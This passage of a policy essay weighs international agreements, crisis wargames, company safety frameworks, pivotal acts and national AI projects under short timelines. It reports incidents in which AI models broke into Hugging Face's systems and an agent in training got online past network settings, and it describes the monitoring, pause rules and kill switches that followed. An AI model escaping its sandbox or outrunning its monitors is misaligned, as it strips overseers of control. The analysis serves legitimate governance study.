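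Guest nevertheless assumed in his forecast that groundwork would shorten the talks only a little. The two positions are compatible because tools mainly determine whether an agreement can work after governments sign it, a stage his forecast hardly covered.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that trained staff are worth having early. *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, contrasts Britain, whose institute had built secure ways of testing models, with the EU, which had legal authority but no testing body that companies and security agencies trusted. CEPA considers this difference decisive for access to sensitive models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Britain's close relationship with the United States must also have helped, so the testers may deserve only part of the credit.

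Germany launched its own AI security institute on 8 June 2026. Grimm, in *Getting frontier access*, thinks pay, a clear mission and fast, flexible hiring will matter most for attracting experts to such bodies. A government can arrange all of these without a treaty.

### Plans for advocates

Research groups and campaigners can prepare too. A memo written for an event in early 2026 advises them to expect a moment like February 2020, just before COVID-19 took over politics. It recommends that each organisation choose the one to three AI crises it thinks most likely, write a detailed task list for each and update the lists twice a year. The organisation can then work backwards from the lists to find out what it lacks, such as contacts among the staff of an important congressional committee.

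The author asked people who expect drastic change within two or three years what they would do when it came. A typical answer was that they would fly to Washington and talk to everyone they knew there. The author had not finished a plan either.

The author published the memo after the July break-in, with a note at the top that some people had found planning processes inspired by it very helpful in responding. This is mildly encouraging, but the note gives no details of what those people did or whether they changed any decision.

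The author also warns that declaring an emergency too early damages an organisation's credibility and that of its allies. The author expects most groups to start too late because they fear this embarrassment.

In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm argues that Congress builds crisis laws almost entirely from existing proposals by people lawmakers already trust. In December 2020, the public learned of the SolarWinds hack, in which spies had entered US government networks through a software update. A federal commission had published more than 80 cybersecurity recommendations nine months earlier. Congress drew heavily on them for a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, but the agency responsible had still not finished the detailed rules at the end of 2025.

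In gabsherm's three examples, which also include the bank rescue and the Patriot Act, the legislation came from relationships inside government, not from outside campaigners. By gabsherm's count, industry has more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists on AI, which puts it in a better position than safety advocates to supply the next text. *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) also describes war games in which the leading AI companies rehearse for a political backlash. If only the companies have a short, workable text ready after a disaster, legislators in a hurry may well use it.

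### Leicht's case against early agreements

Designing an agreement before governments want one may be wasted work. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that AI safety advocates wrongly treat international governance as a coordination problem, in which a clever enough design would satisfy everyone. He thinks the great powers have no incentive to accept any design their rivals could also accept.

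The United States can regulate its own companies, so it needs little from other countries on AI. A Chinese proposal without equally strong American backing would probably fail, because countries that depend on American chips and models would be afraid to join. Verification would also be hard for both powers to accept, since inspectors might need access to closely guarded information such as model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or details of training. Smaller countries have too little leverage to force an agreement, and most know less about AI than the governments they would want to constrain.

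Leicht also thinks governments do not agree on how much AI matters. He points to an American plan that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. A government that understood the stakes would have fought hard over its tier, but he saw little sign that India or the EU did.

Leicht's argument most relevant to short timelines is that governments' views of AI will change several times during any long negotiation. Talks that begin with deepfakes and copyright may end with weapons, and ministers who join late will not trust compromises that junior officials made for other reasons. He thinks the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law on a marginal subject, almost failed this way once AI became politically important. On this view, faster AI progress makes early agreements less likely to last, as well as less likely to come in time.

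His historical example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of the main naval powers. Four years after the First World War, reasonable arguments had still not stopped an expensive naval arms race. He says a treaty became possible only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships.

The example is good evidence that incentives matter, but it also supports the case for preparation. When the conference opened in November 1921, Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, surprised the other delegations with a detailed plan that named ships to scrap. They signed a treaty less than three months later. Battleships were also easy to count, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

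Governments do sometimes bind themselves early. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons from orbit before any state had stationed them there. But neither superpower badly wanted such weapons in orbit, whereas both the United States and China want advanced AI. Leicht's pessimism therefore seems justified for a binding limit on training, but less so for modest measures such as a hotline.

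#### What needs no prior consent

Leicht expects agreements to come from hurried summits after some shock, each dealing with one narrow problem, as the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme did. He warns that such meetings can go badly wrong, citing the Treaty of Versailles, where anger at Germany led negotiators to disregard expert advice. He therefore wants short, modular proposals prepared in advance that leaders could adopt at two in the morning. He also wants more work to inform countries such as Switzerland and Qatar, which often help with negotiations. Wilkinson and colleagues make similar recommendations.

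His objection applies to agreements that governments must accept now, but much less to drafts and tools. Engineers can test whether a chip reports its use accurately before any state has agreed to install it. A complete treaty may no longer be suitable if the political climate changes, but a reliable way to measure computing power would still be useful in many kinds of crisis. This is a reason to start with building tools and training people, then draft short clauses, and draft complete treaties last.

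He says that researchers have made verification technically possible without making it acceptable to governments that fear espionage, and this point counts against the tools as well. A tool that confirmed the size of a training run without exposing the model would reduce this problem, but a government could still suspect that the tool was being used to spy.

Preparing has some value even on a fairly pessimistic estimate. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a crisis two years from now starts serious talks. If it does, preparation adds 37 percentage points to the chance of a timely agreement, which is about 7 points overall. If the prepared work has only an even chance of suiting the crisis, the gain falls to a little under 4 points. If an agreement removes 20 points of risk, as assumed earlier, preparing reduces expected risk by about 0.7 points. That is a good return if the work occupies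 a few dozen people, though the estimate depends heavily on the invented one-in-five chance.

### Playing through an AI crisis

Simulating a crisis is one way to find out what governments would lack in a real one. Girven, who works at the American research institute RAND, counts 52 sessions of such exercises there within about a year, using nine scenarios. The total has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

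*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in the spring of 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the president's most senior security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of them in the last run. The other 33 were analysts.

At the start, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading worldwide and taking over factories. At each stage the players must recommend a response to the president.

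Their advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for trouble around Taiwan. If an AI was acting alone, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. They could hardly do both, so they looked for steps that made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that might be infected.

The players had no detailed plan, no quick way to trace the attack and no good list of the infrastructure most at risk. They wanted to shut down particular systems rather than everything, but doubted that the government could. In all four runs, they wished that a back channel to China on rogue AI already existed. The gaps vary with the crisis. After a scenario about biological threats, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better outbreak surveillance among the capabilities that the government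 should develop.

Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France had similar trouble with a simpler crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions in which 15 to 20 officials played a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, made by a company the state had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the cabinet lost most of its leverage.

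The officials had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they faced instead of responding. They could not assess the model themselves and had to rely on its developer. International talks were too slow to help. RAND published these findings on 1 July 2026, about two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in.

In another RAND scenario, Two Moonshots, the players' advice depended on how much time they thought was left. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential* that players who expected the first country with AGI to gain an advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. If real officials reason the same way, a belief in short timelines could weaken existing institutions.

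In Intelligence Rising, a longer-running game about the years before a crisis, players act as governments and AI companies that are all trying to build radically transformative AI. The game's three lead facilitators reviewed games from September 2020 to July 2024 and found that international agreements came up repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold. Because the study relies on the facilitators' own impressions, it is more useful as a source of ideas than as a measure of how often agreements succeed.

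Governments have started to organise or join such exercises. Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. In July 2026, members of the US House played through a Taiwan crisis with AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to DiMolfetta's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). The G7's finance ministers plan exercises on AI risks to finance, but EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) gives no date for them. Sellers's *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (2026) reports that the planned scenarios resemble cyber catastrophes that insurers have modelled for years. Officials who practise only for familiar attacks may be poorly prepared for an AI system that nobody controls.

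#### What games cannot show

None of these games measures how quickly a real government would decide. A RAND session lasts two hours, during which a week passes in the story, and the players always reach a recommendation by the end. Real ministers can postpone a decision, and they have to deal with lawyers, lobbyists, legislators and voters.

Exercise designers also decide what happens. In Robot Insurgency, investigators establish within a week that AI agents are responsible, which in reality might take months or never happen. The players in Washington did not negotiate with real Chinese officials, so their wish to cooperate does not show whether China would agree. Players can also request a new capability without giving anything up, whereas a real department would have to cut something else to pay for it.

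Games are more reliable at revealing gaps. If experienced officials cannot say who has the power to shut down a system, the government probably has not settled the question. To test whether filling a gap helps, Smith and colleagues intend to give future players the ability to trace the attack quickly, or a plan to criticise.

### The risks of waiting for a crisis

A plan for a crisis is useless if no suitable crisis comes. People could lose control of AI gradually, as in Kokotajlo's example of weak systems that become too profitable to restrain, or a failure could stay hidden inside one company. A crisis could also come too late. With a median of three years to the point of no return, there is about a 67% chance of passing it within four years.

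When a crisis comes, politicians may respond too narrowly, as they have after past disasters, or use it for other purposes, such as punishing companies they dislike. People who have spent years preparing for a crisis may be tempted to treat every incident as one.

Safety advocates sometimes disagree about what to ask for. Some would welcome strict limits on releasing AI products, because they would lower revenue and so reduce investment in more powerful systems. Others think such limits would be harmful if training continued, since the public would learn less about what the systems can do. Advocates would do better to settle this disagreement before a crisis.

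Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach second-best and would prefer governments to agree before anything goes wrong. Ready-made drafts could make early agreement less likely if ministers treat them as a reason to put off a decision. Work that is also useful in ordinary times carries less of this risk. Participants at a meeting, including members of Congress Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, looked for steps worth taking despite uncertain timelines, according to a report by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026). Having people who can test models independently is a good example, because a government can use their work every time a company releases a new model.

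## Whether companies and lone actors do better in a short time

The case for moving effort away from institutions also depends on the faster actors doing enough good. These actors could be companies persuaded to adopt safeguards, a single company that holds back on its own or uses powerful AI to stop everyone else, or a single state that races ahead of its rivals.

There is far more evidence about persuading companies than about any other approach, because the leading companies changed a lot in 2025 and 2026 and published many of those changes.

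### How fast the companies moved

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes what followed. For two weeks, the company halted reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks, on its newest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models used tools. The monitoring required roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had never paused part of its development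 over safety before.

All this happened within four weeks of OpenAI admitting that its models were responsible. The White House accord took ten weeks, and Congress had still passed nothing by December.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company's new monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the agent kept running for two and a half hours, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. OpenAI had said in August that when an alert suggested a serious breach, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could rule out the breach within 30 minutes. If this alert fell under that rule, as an escape to the internet surely should, the company missed its deadline by about two hours.

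OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. A safety case, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, is an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star", so the paper offers only early guidelines.

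On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for halting research jobs. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI now trains its models without internet access. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that Control Room stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works in the system that runs the models, so researchers do not each have to build a stop function into their programs.

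The 35 seconds and the two and a half hours in September measure different things. The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order. Most of the September delay came after a person had begun checking, so some of it was probably spent deciding, which a faster switch does not shorten.

Three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research also reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to the Reuters story *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, published by KSL.

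Anthropic took longer to pause. In August it argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. A pause in release does not by itself stop a company from training models or using them internally, and the July incident began with internal use.

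Premise 4 holds up well on speed. Between July and November, OpenAI imposed rules on itself that a regulator would probably have needed years to write, consult on and defend in court.

### What happened to the warnings

OpenAI could have acted earlier. Months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives because they thought the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The New York Times, whose reporters had seen the messages, reported this on 29 September in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). According to a passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), the employees said that no new security measures followed. OpenAI answered that it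 is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

This matters for the lab-centred strategy because the two employees were the kind of people it relies on. In 2022 Campos and Ace had called any researcher at a leading company who starts to take AI risk seriously a huge win. These two identified roughly the right problem and told the right executives, who put the release date first. One case cannot show how often this happens, and warnings that managers heed rarely reach a newspaper. But it suggests that companies, like governments, may need a shock before they make large sacrifices, although companies then move faster than governments.

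Companies can also easily dismiss employees. In October OpenAI fired three people who had worked on safety, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). They say the company punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers, and they fear it may retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI says that it fired them for mishandling sensitive information and that the commitment stands. Whoever is right, a strategy that works through sympathetic employees depends on their keeping their jobs.

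### How long company promises last

Since 2023 the leading companies have published frameworks that state which dangerous capabilities they look for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic keeps a public record of its revisions. Some of the main changes up to early 2026 made its framework stricter, and others made it looser.

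| Revision | Added or kept | Dropped or loosened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Clearer account of which capabilities call for stronger safeguards | |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards during development, not only before release, for models at the "Critical" level | OpenAI may relax some requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | | The security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
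| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Risk reports, rules for outside review and a safety roadmap | The commitment to pause |

The last row is the most important. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that promise and largely left any decision to pause to the company's leaders. The new version separates what Anthropic will do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

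Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. This claim has some merit, because a public risk report that outsiders review gives critics more to check than a promise about a future emergency. But a company can publish an excellent report without changing what it does. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought that Anthropic had simply broken its word, and some concluded that no company's safety commitments are worth much.

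The pledge lasted two years and five months. That is short if the point of no return is ten years away, but longer than President Biden's executive order on AI lasted. Anthropic has kept revising the policy, which had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast, but it makes a company's current promises hard for outsiders to track.

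OpenAI's framework gives a more encouraging example. It committed the company to pausing development of any model that reached the Critical level until there were adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and much of the work on Astra stayed paused until stricter security requirements were met. The written rule probably helped, since staff who wanted to pause could point to it. But the rule can't explain everything, because the two-week training pause seems to have begun before 7 August. When OpenAI announced its conclusion about Astra, it also said that it would revise the framework.

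Even when a framework is strict, the company enforces it on itself. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, company leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

### Restraint that rivals do not share

Anthropic dropped its pledge partly because a pause by one company may not help. In version 3.0, the company argues that if one developer stopped while others went ahead without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe" (quoted in Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*).

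An example with invented numbers shows when this is right. Suppose four companies are equally likely to be the first to build a dangerous system. The chance of catastrophe is 30% if a careless company is first and 15% if a careful one is. If one of the four becomes careful, the risk falls from 30% to about 26%, or nearly 4 percentage points. But if care slows that company down, so that its chance of being first drops from 25% to 10%, the risk falls by only 1.5 points.

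In the simple model with short timelines, the US–Chinese agreement was worth about 2.9 points. Persuading the company is therefore better than the agreement only if the company loses little of its position by being careful. A law that made all four companies careful would cut the risk by 15 points, so a one-in-four chance of having it in time would be worth as much as the better of the two company results.

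Anthropic's argument is sound but limited, and it is convenient because every company in the race can make it. If they all do, none slows down, even if each would gladly have slowed down with the others. Axios reported that by August all the leading companies had signed a letter on "pacing the frontier", though none was stopping. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products might also break competition law unless a government allowed it.

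### Whether companies need the state

A commenter anticipated much of this in 2022, telling Campos and Ace that companies seldom take costly precautions until a powerful state requires them. The commenter thought that asking nicely might work for a well-funded research lab that does not need to make a profit, but questioned how long any lab would stay in that position. The commenter was certain that asking would not work for the average start-up, which has every reason to cut corners, and therefore wanted more people to work on national policy to improve the less responsible companies.

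Campos largely accepted these points, especially the one about start-ups. He thought that if progress came mainly from building bigger models, smaller companies were probably a concern too, and some might become serious contenders. He did not say what would keep the leading companies paying for safety once they had investors to satisfy. Elsewhere in the comments, he said he still found companies easier to influence than governments.

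The record since then mostly supports the commenter, because the labs did not stay free of commercial pressure. Basu reported that by September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation when it withdrew its pause commitment. Anthropic thus came close to confirming the objection in its own case. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that slowing to a safe pace will take both joint action by the companies and government measures that change their incentives.

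OpenAI's actions over the summer are the best evidence on the other side, because they show that companies sometimes make large sacrifices without a legal order. No law obliged OpenAI to stop training or to use a fifth of the monitored computing power for monitoring, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI had just suffered a public humiliation, Congress was discussing kill switches, and the government had forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June. Fear of regulation can change companies' behavior faster than regulation can, but only while they believe that a government might act. People who want companies to behave well therefore have a reason to keep the threat credible, even if they expect no law in time.

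### One company stopping the others

If a company's restraint does not bind its rivals, it might try to stop them by force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued that one developer's caution could not make the world safe, because a less careful group would build a dangerous system soon afterwards. He thought the first developer would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", a single step large enough to prevent that. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he used the example of destroying all the world's advanced AI chips to indicate roughly how powerful the AI would need to be, and said it was not a real plan. He also thought that any AI too weak to be dangerous would be too weak to perform such an act, so the developer would first have to align a very dangerous system, which he did not expect anyone to manage.

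Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argued the same year against building a company around a plan to shut down its rivals by force. He thought much of the harm would come long before the company acted. Rivals and governments would have good reason to fear it, and they would hurry or arm themselves in response. Its own staff would have reason to distrust one another, since a few of them would end up with enormous power.

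Critch also thought that the plan's supporters wrongly assumed that everyone else would do nothing. A company whose AI could destroy the world's chips could also convincingly show officials what such an AI can do. Governments could then impose limits with some legitimacy, and many people and organisations would have produced the result together.

The two men disagree mainly about how governments would react to such a demonstration. The events of 2026 partly support both. A frightening incident moved the White House to act within ten weeks, which is more than a fatalist would have predicted, but it produced only a pledge. Critch's argument about trust does not depend on how governments would react, because others would start to fear the company as soon as they learned of the plan. Yudkowsky himself called publicly for an international shutdown in 2023.

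#### The unilateralist's curse

A company planning to act for everyone may also be wrong about whether its plan would do good. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described how such errors can lead well-meaning people to do harm. Suppose several actors can each take some step alone, and each estimates its value with some error. The actor who overestimates its value the most is the most likely to take it. A harmful step therefore becomes more likely as the number of actors grows, even if none of them is reckless or selfish.

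Suppose five companies could each take an action that would do harm, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it good and going ahead. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one acts is 41%. To bring that chance back down to 10%, each company would have to cut its error rate to about 2%.

If the five decided by majority vote instead, at least three would have to be wrong at once, which has a probability of under 1%. Voting also blocks some good acts. If each company has a 70% chance of recognising a good act, at least one of the five will almost certainly take it when they are free to act alone, but a majority will approve it only 84% of the time. That loss is worth accepting when a mistake could be catastrophic and permanent. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that actors in this position should share their evidence,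 defer partly to the group, or demand much stronger grounds before going ahead alone.

The 41% is a high estimate for AI companies, because their errors are not independent. Their leaders read the same research and hire from one another. If all five always erred together, the chance would stay at 10%. The true figure is presumably between the two.

The unilateralist's curse is a strong argument against pivotal acts, because they affect everyone and nobody can undo them. It is much weaker against the unilateral pause that Irving describes, because the company bears most of the loss and can start again if it was wrong.

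The same arithmetic counts against institutions that need everyone's consent. If five states each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good treaty, and any of them can block it, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. The Senate's unanimous-consent procedure has the same weakness, since any of a hundred senators can object.

### One state racing ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, and that automated researchers could then make a decade of progress in a year or less. He argued that the resulting superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. He did not think a private company should control it, or that the companies could keep their secrets from Chinese spies. He expected the US government to take over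 the effort by about 2027 or 2028.

His argument about safety depends on the size of the lead. With a lead of a year or two, the United States and its allies could spend some of that time making their systems safe, but with a lead of two months they would have to rush. Once well ahead, they could offer China a share of the benefits if it agreed not to build dangerous systems. So the plan, though led by one state, still ends in an international agreement that somebody would have to negotiate and verify.

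Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reply in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the reasons for racing undermine the case for it. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, China would have as strong a reason to prevent an American project as the United States has to start one. China could speed up its own work, sabotage American data centres or even threaten war. All of these leave less time for safety, and the first may use up the lead that was supposed to provide that time. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also expect rivals to threaten sabotage, but they hope the threat would deter everyone from racing.

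If the lead is only about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, it may already be too small. A national project with military security might lengthen the lead, so the estimate does not refute Aschenbrenner, but the increase would have to be large.

The history of the atomic bomb is mixed evidence for him. The Manhattan Project took only about three years, from the Army's takeover in the summer of 1942 to the first test in July 1945. But its scientists had joined largely because they feared a German bomb, and Germany turned out to be nowhere near one. By the time this was clear, the work had too much momentum to stop. The United States then had four years before the first Soviet test, far longer than anyone expects to lead in AI, and still could not get the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan. A monopoly on superintelligence might be more persuasive than a handful of atomic bombs,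 but it would also frighten people more.

A national project would also take time to set up. If that took a median of three years, and the point of no return had the same median, the project would have an even chance of being ready in time under the simple model, compared with 36% for the agreement. It could be set up faster by absorbing companies that already work well, as NASA absorbed NACA's laboratories. But merging rival companies in an emergency could also be slow and troubled, as the merger that created the Department of Homeland Security was.

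A state can also act alone in a milder way, by regulating the companies on its own territory. This needs no foreign consent, and in the United States it would cover most of the leading developers. In the four-company example, such regulation is the law that makes every company careful, at least if all four are American. People who favour single states because they act quickly may find regulation a better use of that speed than a race, though it is ordinary governance and so supports the other side of the original argument.

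### Company practice as a first draft

The choice between companies and institutions is blurred because lawmakers often copy what companies already do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The laws then influenced companies in turn. OpenAI wrote a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European requirements. A person who helped write a company framework in 2023 may therefore have done more for legislation than many people who lobbied for it.

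Companies can try out monitoring, safety cases and reviews between stages on real models now, and a later agency could adopt whatever works. This could shorten one of the slowest parts of building a regulator, agreeing on methods for applying the law, which delayed both the FDA and the EU. The agency could also adopt whatever works from the minimum standards that the companies have to produce by 31 January 2027 under the White House accord. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development about two weeks before that date, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for legislation and steps Anthropic has already taken towards them.

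Companies will naturally propose rules that suit what they already do, and a rule based on their frameworks can have the same weakness. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them change it if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Such a law makes a company's promises more honest but not stricter, and it would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause.

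What a company does internally can still settle whether a demand such as the Kill Switch Act's is feasible. Before November, a company could have told Congress that nobody knew how to halt thousands of jobs at once without breaking everything else. OpenAI now does this for its research models in 35 seconds and says it is working to bring the delay to zero.
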